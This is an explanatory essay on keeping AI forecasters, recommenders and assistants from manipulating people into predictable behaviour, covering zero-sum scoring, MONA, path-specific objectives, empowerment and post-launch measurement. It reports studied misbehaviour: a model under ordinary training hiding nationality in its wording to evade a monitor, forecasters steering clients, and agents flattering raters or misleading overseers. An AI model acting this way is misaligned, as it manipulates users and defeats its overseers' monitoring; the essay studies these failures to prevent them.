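The second term corrects for sampling error in m. Suppose the app predicts a 90% chance of tea on each of 100 visits, and she orders tea on 82 of them. The estimated gap is 0.0064 − 0.0015, or about 0.005. If it predicts 50% and she orders tea on 50 of the 100 visits, the estimate is slightly below zero. The ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.154 for the exaggerated forecast and 0.25 for the accurate one, so subtracting the entropy reverses the ranking. The estimate is right on average with as few as two visits, though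 very noisy.

This fixes the scoring rule most precisely, because it removes the reward for predictability and keeps the reward for accuracy. But it requires repeating the event under the same conditions, and a founder asking about her startup will launch it only once. It also gives all accurate forecasts the same score. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% for the startup would each prove accurate, so each has a gap of zero, and the forecaster could still determine the startup's chance of success by choosing which one to give.

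If the client can assign a value to each outcome, another approach is to reward the forecaster mostly for how good the outcome is. For the client whose first action succeeds half the time and whose second succeeds a quarter of the time, Boeken and colleagues would reward the forecaster with the value of the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure) plus an accuracy bonus smaller than the difference between the two actions, such as at most 0.2. An honest forecaster then gets at least 0.5 on average, while one who steers the client to the worse action gets at most 0.45. Hudson objects that the approach can fail when the outcome changes what the client values, and a system that shapes preferences might cause such a change.

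### Forecasters that compete

Hudson removes the entropy term in a different way, by having two or more forecasters predict the same thing and paying each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and log loss, the first one's pay is

(entropy + second's gap) − (entropy + first's gap) = second's gap − first's gap

Both predict the same outcome, so its entropy cancels. If one steers the client toward something easy to predict, the other benefits equally.

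In Hudson's scheme, the forecasters predict what will happen under each action, and the client takes the action that gets the most favorable forecast from any of them. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own answers, the client takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that action are honest.

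Suppose both forecasters falsely say that the client's better action has only a 20% chance of success. If one switches to the true 50%, the client takes that action. The honest forecaster then loses 1.00 bit on average and the other loses 1.32, so the shared lie isn't stable. If both instead overstate the worse action's chance of success, one of them can report the true chance without changing the client's choice, and will also lose less than the other.

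Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules have this property. Incentives for honesty of this kind are therefore unlikely to appear by accident.

The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and training optimized directly through the forecast's effect on the client's choice. With ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the client took. Its accuracy across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept rising. Zero-sum training could also repair a model that had already learned to manipulate. The version that compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model repaired it faster and more fully than training the model where it had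 no influence.

The method takes few extra resources, since one model can supply both forecasts. But competition alone doesn't remove the reward for influencing people. If the woman in the café sees only the first app's forecast of 90%, her chance of ordering tea rises to 82%, and that app's expected loss is 0.72 bits, compared with 1.00 for a rival that forecast 50%. The forecasts need to be conditional on everything through which they could influence her. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about restaurants without specifying the dish, which leaves the forecaster free to influence what the professor orders.

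The theorem also assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. If one has more information about tea drinkers than its rival, it would still gain by turning the woman into a tea drinker, because it would then outpredict its rival by more.

### Training that looks only one step ahead

The reward for changing a person usually comes later, so developers can remove much of the incentive by counting only immediate results. If they score each trip separately, the travel assistant never gains by persuading its user to always want an aisle seat.

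But an assistant trained this way has no reason to plan ahead for her benefit either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, get the foresight from an overseer instead:

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Training maximizes this sum one step at a time and passes no credit back from later steps. The paper uses the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learner can have an incentive to control all of them.

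In one test, a language model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others, and to use this tone as a code for nationality when deciding on the loan. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect the code. The model trained with *MONA* got about the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

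In this test, the first step makes the second step easier, much as today's recommendations can make a user more predictable. But none of the tests involved changing people, so they support the method only by analogy.

The approval must not depend on what the action leads to. When the researchers based approval on the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the coded language came back. For a personal assistant, this means the overseer can't approve actions because they raised the next week's engagement, since that would again reward the assistant for the later effects of its actions.

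A system trained with the method in *MONA* won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. The paper gives the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. It describes the method as unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommends monitoring them instead.

Looking only one step ahead also doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. A chatbot can still flatter the person who rates its answer, and an agent can still try to mislead the overseer whose approval it needs. It doesn't address selection between systems either, which exposed hidden incentives even in Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners. A company that trains ten assistants with *MONA* and keeps the one with the best six-month retention would bring back a similar incentive.

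### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Developers sometimes want a system to plan ahead, but not to pursue its goals by changing the user's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily damage it, as with political beliefs. Its method scores each action only on the effects that don't pass through the delicate part, by computing the reward as if that part had developed as it would have under some default action.

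In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. It can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause, so it takes the short route if the person ends up in the river by accident.

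They also tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate but allowing the recommender to influence their loyalty to the site. Each recommender's selection score used either the readers' original interests or an estimate of how those interests would have developed without that recommender. Readers' interests then drifted more slowly, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training time rose by less than 15%. Context swapping, the earlier countermeasure, slowed the drift only at first and led to more drift by the end.

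Readers' interests still drifted. In this simulation, readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing each reader their favorite topic. This narrowed readers' interests even though the recommender had no incentive to narrow them.

A system can still change people by accident when training no longer favors changing them. The caption keyboard made people's writing more predictable without any incentive to do so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a requirement they call stability, that behavior not aimed at the delicate part is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But extreme content that wins immediate clicks could still radicalize readers. A penalty on preference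 shifts, like the one in Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender, also covers accidental changes, but it reduced that recommender's engagement by 30%.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several other proposals work in the same way, including Everitt and colleagues' separate model of the user's original preferences and Armstrong and colleagues' fix for riggable learning. Another is *decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. It collects feedback on a different action from the one the agent took, so an action that tampers with the feedback doesn't benefit from doing so. All of these proposals also need stability, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say earlier work had not acknowledged.

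Path-specific objectives require developers to draw the causal diagram, measure something like a person's beliefs, decide which parts of her life are delicate, and estimate what she would have wanted without the system. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't reveal what she would have wanted, so developers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Rewarding control

All the methods so far leave a system indifferent to whether people become more predictable. Another approach rewards the system for preserving something that predictability might reduce.

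Training could include a bonus for varied behavior, but a system can earn that bonus by making people act more randomly. The café app could do this by giving the woman contradictory advice every morning or persuading her to toss a coin.

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids this by measuring control. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the future state of her surroundings:

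empowerment = max [H(future state) − H(future state | actions)]

The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. The first term is the variety of what could happen, and the second is the part of that variety that her actions don't determine. If eight actions lead reliably to eight different rooms, she has 3 bits of empowerment. In the café, suppose the future state is the drink she gets and she tries both orders equally often:

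| What the café does | H(drink) | H(drink given her order) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what she orders | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Gets one order in ten wrong | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Serves a drink at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sells only tea | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A bonus for variety would treat the first three cafés alike. Empowerment gives no credit for the randomness in the third.

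The maximum is hard to compute in realistic settings, so recent work mostly uses *effective empowerment*, the information carried by the actions a person actually takes. If the woman orders tea 90% of the time and always gets what she orders, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, although her original empowerment is still 1 bit. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment could gain by disrupting a habit she enjoys. An assistant rewarded for original empowerment would leave the habit alone, but it would also lose no reward by talking her into always having tea, as long as she could still order coffee.

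### What empowering assistants have achieved

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared empowerment with the usual approach of inferring a person's goal. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trap a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant can move the blocks.

| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
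| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistant was faster when it had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made further progress. The empowering assistant avoided wrong guesses by not inferring a goal, but it took nearly twice as many steps as the best goal-inferring one.

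Later methods estimate effective empowerment with neural networks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tested one such method in the cooking game Overcooked with simulated human partners. Its assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens, compared with 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2 for an assistant that inferred rewards. In all three kitchens, the method from *AvE* did worse than an assistant acting at random, so the results depend heavily on how well a method estimates empowerment.

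The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward for the person on average. The proof assumes that every state of the world is reachable and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over those states, but real goals are not spread evenly. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and so give up many possible vacations. An assistant that maximized the couple's options would get in the way of that choice.

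Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants. They reasoned that a programmer exerts little control while typing boilerplate, because the text is predictable. They picked a random point in each of a set of existing programs and used a language model to estimate how surprising the following text was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose total surprise stayed below a threshold, and to stop there so that the programmer takes over when there is a real choice to make.

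Eighteen people tried this empowering assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would rather use the empowering one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions wasn't statistically significant. All the tasks were programming puzzles, so the results may differ for ordinary software.

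These are good results for a coding assistant, but they provide little evidence about predictability. The training used only a rough upper limit on empowerment, and Ellis and colleagues didn't measure whether people's later choices became more varied. Completing the predictable parts could even make those choices less varied. In the caption experiment, people used fewer unpredictable words even when the keyboard made suggestions only if it was fairly confident.

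Empowering one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander to small grid worlds like those in *AvE*. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, a trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did.

The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred its user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, while one that maximized its user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. If they are right, this is a small example of the predictability hazard in which the harm falls on a third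 person. The empowering assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

In 106 layouts, rewarding the assistant only for the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander. Rewarding it for the user's and the bystander's empowerment together raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached their own goals significantly less often.

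*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes the standard measure of empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality, their goals, and how to combine the empowerment of several people. By that measure, a menu with a thousand drinks gives a customer nearly 10 bits of empowerment, even if they give up after the first page. The paper proposes a measure based on people's possible goals and a model of how they behave, including their mistakes. This is more realistic, but a wrong model of people would distort the objective.

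### Measuring the effect

None of these methods rules out accidental change, so developers also need to check what happens to people after launch. The basic way to do this is to withhold the system from a randomly chosen group of users. Suppose a newly trained predictor's log loss on the choices of users with the system falls from 2.0 bits before launch to 1.6 after, while the loss for the group without it falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The system then accounts for about 0.3 bits of the drop, and something else, such as the season, accounts for the rest.

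The comparison has to include people who quit. Suppose half the users have 1 bit of entropy and half have 3, for an average of 2 bits. If everyone in the second half leaves, the average drops to 1 bit even though the remaining users' behavior hasn't changed. One drawback of the test is that some people go without a useful product for months. Another is that they may still pick up new habits from friends who have it.

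*Performative Power*, by Hardt and colleagues, offers a different measure, the average amount a platform could change people's behavior by taking the action that would change it most. The café app could raise the woman's chance of ordering tea from 50% to 90% by announcing 100%, so its power over her is 0.4. A platform with power close to zero has little to gain from steering people, whatever its objective. The measure counts every kind of change, including changes that make people harder to predict, so it shows where the hazard is possible but not whether it has occurred.

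The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their recommender systems, and to pay for an independent audit. It doesn't require them to test whether users have become more predictable. The platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Users who choose that feed could serve as a comparison group, though they may differ from other users.

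The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that openly nudged its users into more regular habits would probably fall outside the ban. Meta's and OpenAI's statements about their personal agents don't show whether either company voluntarily runs such a test.
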